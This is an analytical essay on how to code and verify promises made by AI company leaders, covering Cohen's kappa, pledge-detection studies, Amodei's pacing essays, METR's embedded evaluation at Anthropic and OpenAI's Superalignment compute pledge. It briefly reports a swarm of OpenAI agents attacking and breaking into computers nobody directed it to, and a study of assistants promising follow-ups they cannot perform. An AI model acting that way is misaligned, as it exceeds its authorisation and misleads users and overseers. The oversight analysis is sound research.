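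Election coders require pledges to be testable because they want to know what share of them parties fulfil, and they have to be able to check a pledge to code it as fulfilled or unfulfilled. This makes an election pledge different from a promise in Searle's sense. *We will Reduce Taxes* (Fornaciari, Runeson and colleagues, 2021) gives "we promise safety to all children" as an example of an untestable statement. Election coders would leave it out even though the speaker explicitly says "we promise".

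Some sentences are counted as promises in a manifesto but might not be promises elsewhere. One pledge from an Indian manifesto is "Five new IITs will be established before 2005" (IITs are the Indian Institutes of Technology). The sentence doesn't mention who will establish them, but readers can infer that the party will, because it is asking for their votes based on what it will do in office. An AI executive who told a conference that five new data centres will open before 2030 might only be making a forecast.

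Coders need one column for whether a clause in an executive's remarks is a prediction, an aspiration or a promise, and another for whether outsiders could check it. A count of promises kept and broken should include only those that outsiders could check. The rest should be counted separately, because it would be useful to know if they made up most of a company's promises.

Election researchers also grade pledges by how firm and how specific they are. "We will" is firm and "we want to" is soft. Fornaciari and colleagues call specific pledges narrow and generic ones broad. In the Swedish manifestos they studied, 23 percent of sentences contained a narrow pledge and 9 percent a broad one. A pledge can be soft and narrow, like "We want to hire 500 midwives next year", or firm and broad, like "We will stand up for midwives". The three-word phrase that best distinguished pledges in the Swedish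 texts was "Vi vill också", meaning "We also want", so the coders apparently accepted soft wording if the content was concrete. Under the questions above, many of those sentences would be aspirations.

To test agreement, three trained coders labelled the same 100 Indian sentences, and two labelled the same 100 Swedish ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.65 for India and 0.61 for Sweden. Coders train for several days and then spend six to eight hours on each manifesto, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

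A better explanation is that the definition is hard to apply. *Narrow but underdetermined*, a critique based on a coding project, argues that the narrow definition is less straightforward than it appears, because the words of a pledge often leave its meaning open. Petry and Duval, who studied Canadian parties, warn that subjective judgment can affect both what counts as a pledge and what counts as keeping it. Müller (2019), in *Accountability and the Democratic Mandate*, compared nine pledge scholars with more than 90 untrained online workers and found that the scholars had a much narrower idea of what a pledge was.

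### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of clauses on which two coders agree can make their rules look better than they are, because coders who labelled clauses by tossing coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. In the following invented example, coders A and B each sorted 100 clauses into promises and everything else.

| | B: promise | B: not a promise | Total |
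|---|---|---|---|
| A: promise | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: not a promise | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 clauses, so observed agreement is 0.80. A uses the label "promise" for 35 percent of clauses and B for 25 percent. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "promise" for 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of the clauses and "not a promise" for 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.575. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

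κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.225 / 0.425 ≈ 0.53

Fornaciari and colleagues call their 0.61 and 0.65 "substantial" agreement, following a common convention, and 0.53 falls slightly short. The convention is only a rule of thumb, and it is more useful to see how such a level of agreement affects a published count.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company failed to do what it said in 12 of the 40 clauses that at least one coder called a promise. Both coders marked four of these as promises, only A marked six, and only B marked two. A would then report ten broken promises out of 35, and B would report six out of 25. If they counted only the 20 promises they agreed on, they would report four. A newspaper could truthfully print that researchers had found ten broken promises, or four, without anyone disagreeing about what the company did. With a kappa of about 0.5, the coders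 should publish the range and the list of clauses instead of one number.

Kappa also doesn't show which way the coders disagree. If A and B had each marked ten clauses that the other didn't, and agreed on the same 20 promises and 60 others, kappa would be 0.52, almost the same as in the first example, but each coder would have counted 30 promises. The lopsided disagreement in the first example suggests that A has a lower threshold than B, perhaps because A treats every "we will" as a promise, and a clearer rule might fix that. An even split is more likely to mean that the remarks are unclear.

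Reporting only the percentage of agreement can also make coding look more reliable than it is when a label is rare, as promises are in executives' remarks. Suppose two coders each mark four clauses out of 100 as promises, but only two of those clauses are the same, and they agree that 94 are something else. They agree 96 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.48, because nearly all of that agreement is about clauses that are plainly not promises.

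### Finding promises automatically

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. They judge a program by its precision (the share of flagged passages that are promises) and its recall (the share of all promises that it flags). The F1 score combines the two.

Fornaciari and colleagues trained programs to detect pledges, using 12,827 sentences from 27 Swedish and Indian manifestos. About 28 percent of the sentences contained a pledge. The best programs reached an F1 of about 85 out of 100 on the Swedish texts and 77 on the English-language Indian texts, while simpler programs that relied on word counts scored 74 and 73. But a program trained on Swedish manifestos scored only about 70 on Indian ones, and programs trained on Indian manifestos scored between 56 and 60 on Swedish ones. These programs used BERT, a language model from 2018, so the scores are now mostly of historical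 interest.

The programs used phrases like "will be launched" and "in five years" as clues to a pledge in the Indian texts, but "The Congress will", which names a party, was more common in sentences without a pledge. "Will" was therefore poor evidence of a pledge even in manifestos, which parties write to make pledges.

*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes PromiseEval, a competition to find promises in companies' reports on their environmental, social and governance work. In English, entrants scored between 0.59 and 0.82 out of 1 at deciding whether a passage contained a promise. About three-quarters of the English passages did, so a program that always answered yes would have labelled most passages correctly.

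The organisers define "promise" very broadly, to include commitments, principles such as diversity, and strategies such as forming partnerships. By the standards of speech-act theory, many of these are attitudes or statements of intention, not promises. Seki, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Promise*, report kappas from 0.65 to 0.96 for human coders who applied the same definition. This agreement shows that the coders understood their instructions in the same way, but the label they agreed on still combines three different things. A more recent system, *ESGPT* (2026), also groups promises with goals and targets in estimating when they could be verified.

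The proportion of promises that coders find also depends on which passages they code. In the PromiseEval data, only 42 percent of the Chinese passages contained a promise. Chen and colleagues explain that the Chinese coders labelled every page of a report, while the other coders concentrated on sections where promises were likely. Similarly, someone who codes an executive's ten most famous quotations will find a higher proportion of promises than someone who codes ten whole interviews.

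*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest of these projects to the procedure above. It studies AI assistants that say things like "I will remind you tomorrow" when they have no means of doing so. Its detector uses a large language model to extract every commitment to act after the current reply, and records the exact words, the act, who is to perform it, the trigger and any time expression. The detector's instructions list what to include, such as "I'll get back to you with the results", and what to leave out, such as "I can help you set reminders", which only describes an ability.

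Two people independently labelled 100 of the assistants' replies by overall outcome, such as an empty promise or an honest refusal, and their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.94. The human coders found a commitment in 94 percent of the replies the detector flagged as containing one, but the detector flagged only 69 percent of the replies in which the coders found a commitment.

The detector did much worse on ordinary conversations. Tang and colleagues ran it on public logs of people chatting with older assistants and had humans check 49 of the empty promises it reported. Only seven were real. Most of the others were lines in a story or email the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. Promises were rare in the logs but common in the main experiment, where every user had asked for something to happen later. An hour-long interview with an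 executive is probably more like the logs in this respect.

In another test, Tang and colleagues compared the detector with an existing collection of dialogues in which coders had marked commissives. Kappa was only 0.10, mainly because those coders had also counted accepting and declining offers as commissives.

### What would not carry over to executives

None of these projects tested a program on executives' speech, which lacks much of what made their tasks easier. Manifestos and company reports are prepared texts, and their sentences mostly make sense on their own. Fornaciari's programs generally did worse when they were also given the preceding sentence. In an interview, though, the preceding sentence may be the question, and Hassabis's "I think so" can't be interpreted without it.

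The detector for AI assistants also has the advantage that a single user has asked for a particular thing, so there is little doubt about who the hearer is or whether they want it. In that setting, "I'll follow up on Monday" is reasonably clear as a promise, and the detector has no separate label for statements of intention. An executive who says the same about a product at a conference may just be describing the company's plans. The detector records whether the assistant or somebody else will act, but it has no label for a "we" that may mean the company or the whole industry.

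Tang and colleagues could also check whether an assistant was able to keep its promise by looking at a list of its tools. Coders have no such list for a chief executive, whose power to delay a release may depend on the board, the investors and what competitors do later.

A current language model could still be useful as an additional coder if it received the transcript, the questions and the order in which to ask them. Its users would have to compare its labels with human labels for the same kind of material, since a good score on manifestos or customer requests is weak evidence of how well it would code interviews.

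### What vague wording does to later scoring

Coders who have identified a promise still have to find out whether the company kept it. Programs such as *PledgeTracker* (2025) help by monitoring whether already identified pledges are being fulfilled. But monitoring doesn't help if the promise's wording leaves unclear what would count as keeping it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments gave no criteria for fulfilment, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no questions, for 480 scores in all. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

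Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the percentage is not corrected for chance. If both researchers answered yes at about the rate found in the final scores, they would have agreed about 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement. All the authors then discussed the disputed scores, and they published every final score with a justification so that readers can challenge individual scores.

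The promise to protect children, for example, is hard to score. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even if a company did contradictory things elsewhere. Another team could reasonably have refused the point, because the words "protecting children" don't settle which decision is right.

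Some of the 30 questions also require more than the companies promised. The companies promised only to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments, but they earned points only if they shared information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing it with governments. A company that tried to share information and failed would have kept its promise but scored zero on that question. Another question is whether an industry forum shares information about risks, but the commitments say only that the forum "can facilitate" this. Under the procedure above, coders would not have reached the question about promises for that clause.

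A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and on some subjects they have good reason not to. Security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. A company might protect its weights very well but prefer not to disclose how. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies without models that generate audio or images received the points automatically.

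The study provides good evidence about how much companies disclose, but weaker evidence about how many promises they broke. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to choose the quotations after the outcome is known. If a company closes its safety team, a critic can search everything its chief executive ever said about safety and easily find a few warm sentences that now look like broken promises. The critic has no reason to search for remarks about plans that went ahead. Coders can prevent this by fixing the list of sources and the range of dates in advance. It also helps to have one person code the remarks and another check what happened, since "we will" sounds more like a promise to someone who knows that the company did not follow through. Tang and colleagues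 similarly did not tell their human coders which AI model had written a reply.

Merging clauses is easier to do by accident. A coder who gave the executive's remarks at the head teachers' meeting a single label would probably choose "promise", because "you can hold me to that" is the most memorable part. If the tutor wasn't ready in May, the company would appear to have broken a promise, when the executive had only made a forecast. The opposite mistake is to count a promise each time the executive repeats it. An executive may repeat one promise in five interviews, so the repeated clauses should share a number.

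Headlines mix the reporter's choice of verb with the executive's, as they did in the coverage of Altman's post about pacing the frontier. Coding headlines instead of remarks also skews the sample of remarks. Müller analysed almost 500,000 newspaper statements about election promises in four countries and found 1.5 to 2 times as many about broken promises as about fulfilled ones. Thomson and colleagues found that most parties that entered government fulfilled a large share of their pledges, but someone who coded only the newspapers would have concluded that parties usually break them.

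## Sorting the sentences of Amodei's two essays on slowing AI

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told it to attack. In the sequel, published on 30 November, he outlined a law to govern the pace of AI and described what Anthropic had done so far without such a law.

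Both essays mix forecasts, advice, plans and promises, often within a few lines. The table shows ten clauses from the essays, labelled using the coding procedure, which classes recommendations and reports about the past as "other".

| Quotation | Essay | Deciding marker | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" | September | "I believe" comes just before it, and it names no act by Anthropic | Prediction |
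| "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | September | "Could", with a date 6–12 months ahead | Prediction |
| "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" | September | "Must", with a "we" that covers the industry | Other (recommendation) |
| "Progress will still seem fast" | September | "Will", with progress as the subject | Prediction |
| "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" | September | The company's name, "committing", and an act it can perform alone | Promise |
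| "We intend this to be part of a broader push" | September | "Intend", with nobody given a claim | Statement of intention |
| "Frontier AI companies within democratic countries coordinate" | September | Competitors would have to act too | Other (recommendation) |
| "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments" | September | Governments would do the attempting | Other (recommendation) |
| "begun working with embedded evaluators" | November | It describes something already under way | Other (report) |
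| "steps which we hope to formalize over time" | November | "Hope to" | Aspiration |

The forecast about diseases is harder to refute than its date suggests. If most major diseases are still around in 2036, Amodei can answer that AI could have cured them if hospitals and regulators had moved faster. He has some influence over the outcome, since Anthropic sells AI to researchers, but he doesn't say the company will cure anything.

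Amodei calls his remark about the swarm "my worry", but coders can still treat it as a prediction because the belief behind the worry can turn out to be wrong. Counting from September 2026, the predicted date falls between March and September 2027. But he hedges twice, with "could" and "capable", and he is imagining a swarm with greater abilities than OpenAI's and a similar tendency to go astray. Good evidence that no swarm of the time came close to having such abilities would prove him wrong, but an undamaged internet in October 2027 would not.

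Amodei himself limits the recommendation "We must slow the pace". The next sentence begins "Progress will still seem fast", and later he explains that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, describes the essay as a call for companies to slow their "rollout" of powerful tools, which is a different request. A company could slow its rollout by releasing fewer products while improving its unreleased models as fast as ever, without taking the time for safety that Amodei asks for.

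Amodei follows the promise with a statement of intention that is easy to mistake for part of it. He writes that Anthropic intends the promised step to be part of a wider effort to "redouble" its work on safety, but he gives no figure for money, people or computing power. If Anthropic let the evaluators in but spent no more on safety than before, it would have kept its promise without carrying out that intention.

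### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company admits outside evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He adds that the steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

Amodei's description of the first step begins "Each frontier AI company commits". This describes what the plan would have every company do. It can't be a promise on its own, because he has no authority to commit Google or OpenAI to anything. The promise comes a few lines later, when he writes that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now". The details of what Anthropic promised are in the earlier description. The evaluators are to have "ongoing, employee-like access", and their job is to check that the company follows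 its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well aligned its models are, including during training.

Amodei's sentence is probably a promise, despite its verb form. People normally make promises by saying "I promise", while "I am promising" sounds more like a description of what someone is doing. But "now" makes it unlikely that Amodei was only describing something in progress, and in the sequel he uses the past tense, writing that Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to the step. "Unilaterally" also means that the commitment has no unstated condition that competitors do the same, so Anthropic can't excuse itself by pointing out that they haven't let anyone in.

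The sentence doesn't name anyone to whom Anthropic owes the access, so one could call it a vow instead of a promise. Anthropic more or less answered this a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it introduced the arrangement with the words "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making." The public is therefore the natural recipient of the promise, and people outside the company have grounds to complain if the arrangement ends.

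Nothing similar accompanies the other two steps. The second, according to Amodei, "requires industry-wide coordination", and some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" without the government's support, presumably because the law restricts agreements between competitors. He could still have promised that Anthropic would accept any speed limit that the other frontier companies accept, and everyone could have seen whether that condition was met. He makes no such offer when he sets out the plan. The third step is a task for governments, and he asks them only to attempt it "to the extent this is possible".

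In the sequel, he rewords the second step so that "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". He now names governments first, which moves the step a little further from anything Anthropic could do alone. For the third step, he now says the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Much of the sequel is about legislation. Amodei proposes five principles for a law:

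- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- they must test the models and submit to audits;
- they must admit embedded evaluators;
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- the law must pace the frontier more generally.

These are recommendations to lawmakers. Of the five, Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators.

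Amodei describes what the company would do about the rest, before any law exists, in one long sentence. He writes that Anthropic, to demonstrate its belief in the principles, has "taken a number of actions" as first steps towards following them voluntarily, which it hopes "to formalize over time". The statement that it has taken actions is a report, which is true or false today, while the hope to formalize them is an aspiration with no date. He doesn't define "formalize", but it most likely means making a written rule of something Anthropic already does. Until it does so, Anthropic could stop any of these actions without breaking its word, unless it made a separate promise about that action.

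The most definite action is the delay of at least six weeks, reported by Landymore, in training Anthropic's next model. People can check the delay because it has a minimum length. Until the six weeks have passed, the announcement is at least a statement of intention, and its exact wording would show whether it was more than that.

### What Anthropic did about the evaluators

On 15 October, about a month after the first essay, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR would publish its findings. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into.

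In its October announcement, Anthropic restates the promise loosely, as a September commitment to "stronger independent, third-party assessment". A company could fulfil that by hiring a better auditor once a year, whereas Amodei had promised a team with continuing access. The access Anthropic then describes is closer to his wording than to its own summary, so the loose summary seems to have done no harm. But in a later dispute, someone who quoted only the October version would be holding the company to less than it promised.

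EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the size of the team and quotes Irene Solaiman, a Hugging Face policy chief, who thought the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) explains the terms in more detail in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The six researchers have internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and information about how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing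 what Anthropic cut.

Reporters had described the promise before any of this existed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, changed "ongoing" to "permanent". If Anthropic ended the arrangement in 2029, it would plainly break a promise of permanent access, but it's less clear whether it would break a promise of ongoing access. Although Anthropic had given no end date, most people wouldn't take "ongoing" to mean "forever".

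Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubted that the promise was worth much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

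This is an objection to what Anthropic promised, but the promise still stands. It matters more if Gyges is right about authority. A bank doesn't need to promise that its government supervisors may stay, because it can't send them home, but METR's researchers have only Anthropic's promise to rely on.

So far the evidence suggests that Anthropic is keeping its word. The team is in place, and the published terms match the essay's description fairly closely. But a promise of ongoing access has to be kept continuously, and METR's first long report gives some reason to keep watching. METR disclosed that one of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also acknowledged that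 criticizing a company's redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Halfway through the same project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. This looks bad because Amodei described checking that a company follows its safety practices as part of the evaluators' job. But the project began on 12 August, a month before he made his promise, and the promise doesn't list particular checks. Critics would have a better case if Anthropic cancelled a similar check by the embedded team.

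### Endorsements, a vow and a dare

Musk and Hassabis endorsed the September essay but, in the words Berkowitz quoted, did not say what their own companies would do. They agreed *that* companies should slow down, which is an opinion, rather than agreeing *to* slow down, which would be a commitment. In the coding procedure, their remarks get the label "other", as recommendations do.

It also isn't obvious what they were agreeing with. A reader can endorse the essay because recursive self-improvement is dangerous, because governments should talk to China, or because outside evaluators are a good idea. Of these, Google DeepMind or SpaceX could act alone only on the evaluators. Altman took up that part in his reply, but Hassabis and Musk, as quoted, did not, so a critic can't fairly accuse either of breaking his word if his company never lets evaluators in.

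Hassabis's endorsement fits his answer at Davos about advocating a pause. On both occasions he said what he would favour, which makes it more likely that he meant it, but repeating a preference doesn't make it a promise.

The leaders' reported remarks don't support Berkowitz's phrase "vowed to limit themselves", because in them no leader promises to limit his own company's pace. In Gibson's headline, AI leaders "join call for a slowdown", and "join" is accurate because people can join such a call without promising to slow down themselves.

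David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, which drew attention to the difference between what their leaders urged and what the companies had promised to do. He was asking for a new promise, so a company that ignores him hasn't broken one. But his dare challenges the weakest part of Amodei's essay, the sentence "We must slow the pace," because this advice to the whole industry also applies to Anthropic.

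Amodei had already given part of an answer. A coordinated strategy, he wrote, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Slowing down alone would mean making that sacrifice. In the sequel he adds that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In a footnote he allows that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues from this concession that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, falling back a little would harm its mission less than Amodei's argument suggests. Anthropic's six-week delay in November accepted Sacks's dare at least in a small way, since the company announced it without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

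### The report that Anthropic had doubled its speed

On 5 November, between the two essays, METR published its findings on whether Anthropic was speeding up. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A summary of the story on the website of WGAU, a Georgia radio station, also titled *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said Anthropic was doing so "despite" Amodei's calls to slow down. The "amid" in both titles only means that the two things happened at the same time, but "despite" suggests that Anthropic was going against what its chief executive had said, which is the accusation that needs testing.

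METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

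Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis could give a ratio from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

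Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those whose results a program or another model can grade. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

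Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this project Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, whereas the terms it announced in October for the embedded team limit redactions to narrow categories. The redactions therefore don't show that Anthropic broke the October terms, but they do show how much such terms affect what readers get to see.

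Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets that could help competitors speed up. In the remarks Brinsa reports, McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic should be slowing down.

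### A broken promise, an unmet aspiration or neither

The argument that Amodei broke a promise starts with how readers would have understood him. As chief executive of a leading AI company, he wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace", announced in the same essay that Anthropic was committing itself to part of the plan, and won praise for it. Many readers will have come away believing that Anthropic was going to slow down. He also wrote that the evaluators would make "any pacing commitments" verifiable, and it would be odd to arrange to verify commitments that nobody meant to make. Anthropic also had the power to slow down. Discussing METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reminds readers that the labs could choose to stop.

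On the other side, Amodei marked only one step as a commitment and explained why the others had to wait for other people. He gave no speed, date or act by which Anthropic would slow down, so no one could identify a day on which the company broke its supposed promise. "Any pacing commitments" most naturally refers to the agreements that the second and third steps are meant to produce. A reader who believed that Anthropic had promised to slow down on its own had confused the advice with the promise, as the headline writers did.

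The dates also weaken the accusation. METR's comparison covers roughly the year to October 2026, and Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so between ten and eleven months of that year had already passed. Suppose the index rose by one point a month in the earlier period and by two points a month during METR's year. If Anthropic had returned to one point a month on the day of the essay, the average for the year would have fallen only from 2.0 to about 1.9. METR's estimate is far too uncertain to detect that difference, so the report can't show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's advice.

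The report does support Amodei's premise. His first reason for writing was the speed-up, which he said was starting to happen at Anthropic and elsewhere. In November, outsiders with access to Anthropic's data found roughly what he had described.

"Unmet aspiration" is a better description, since Amodei did call pacing the frontier the "goal" of his plan. Nobody had reached that goal by early November, but it was less than two months old, had no deadline, and depended on governments and competitors, so "unmet" means little more than "unfinished". A doubling on tests can't show whether the goal was met, because Amodei wanted companies to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and an index of capabilities does not measure risk prevention. METR came nearer to that question in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).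 It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The companion paper also contains a complaint about an assertion rather than a promise, and this complaint is probably more serious than the one in the headlines. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic can reply that its best estimate was below two, and that it thought even that estimate was more likely to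 be too high than too low. The public sentence was therefore defensible when Anthropic published it, but it gave readers a false sense of how close the estimate was to two.

Based on the evidence from November, Anthropic had not broken a promise to slow down, nor had it clearly failed to follow its own advice. A fair test of whether it followed that advice would cover the months after September 2026, and the METR team inside the company is well placed to run it. If Anthropic's models are still improving at twice the old rate in the summer of 2027, and there is no agreement to slow the industry, critics will be able to say that Amodei didn't follow the advice he gave everyone. They will be able to call this a broken promise only if Anthropic has by then turned its first steps into a formal limit on its own speed.

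## Three disputed statements: safety compute, advertising and the pause pledge

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will follow the advice in Amodei's essays. Three older statements are easier to judge because the companies that made them have since acted in ways that critics describe as going back on their word. OpenAI disbanded a safety team less than a year after announcing a large share of computing power for the team's work, and later put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove a commitment to pause.

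### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its task was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company stated a goal, "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." It also wrote that, over those four years, it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. (Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.)

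The goal is an aspiration, despite its deadline. OpenAI called it "incredibly ambitious" and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", so OpenAI will not have broken a promise if it has no solution by July 2027.

The statement about compute is much closer to a promise. OpenAI could decide how to use its own chips, and it gave a figure. It made the statement on a page inviting researchers to apply for jobs, so it had a reason to want them to believe it. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Even if "we are dedicating" only reports something already under way, the report was false when OpenAI published it if nobody was setting the compute aside.

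In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work and reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20 percent. The sources said that the team got its computing power through an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, while another said they had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

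One of the sources also said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. The South China Morning Post left "to date" out of the pledge and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which seems to include chips OpenAI hadn't bought yet.

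The table shows how much these readings differ if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. For the last row, OpenAI's total compute is also assumed to have doubled every year after that.

| Reading | Units owed over four years | Units owed by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the July 2023 compute every year | 80 | 17 |
| 5 percent of it every year | 20 | 4 |
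| 1 percent of it for three years, then 17 percent | 20 | 1 |
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has each year | 300 | 17 |

If OpenAI owed 17 units by the time it disbanded the team, it had fallen far behind. If it owed four, the sources' accounts don't show whether it had fallen short, because a team that had received exactly four would also say it never got anything close to 20 percent. If it owed one, it may even have been ahead. The most helpful figure would be the amount of compute the team received, which Kahn does not report.

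It isn't clear who was supposed to get the compute either. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI dedicates it to "this effort", just after mentioning the new team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to solving the problem and says it expects "many teams to contribute". A defender of OpenAI could therefore say the company can still keep its word by supporting other teams' alignment research until July 2027. This gets easier with time, because 20 percent of what OpenAI had in 2023 is a shrinking share of its total compute.

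The refusals are the weak point of this defence. A company that planned to spend a fifth of its compute on a problem would normally have welcomed requests for more compute from the team working on it. Altman and Brockman also could have explained the 20 percent when they answered Leike in public, but they don't mention compute in the passages that Kahn quotes. They thanked him, said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and described a plan to rely more on testing models under development.

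OpenAI most likely made a promise, and the researchers who joined the team because of it have good reason to feel the company broke it. But its wording makes this very hard to prove. Although the 20 percent figure made the promise sound exact, people also needed to know how much was due each year and who would receive it.

### Advertising as "a last resort"

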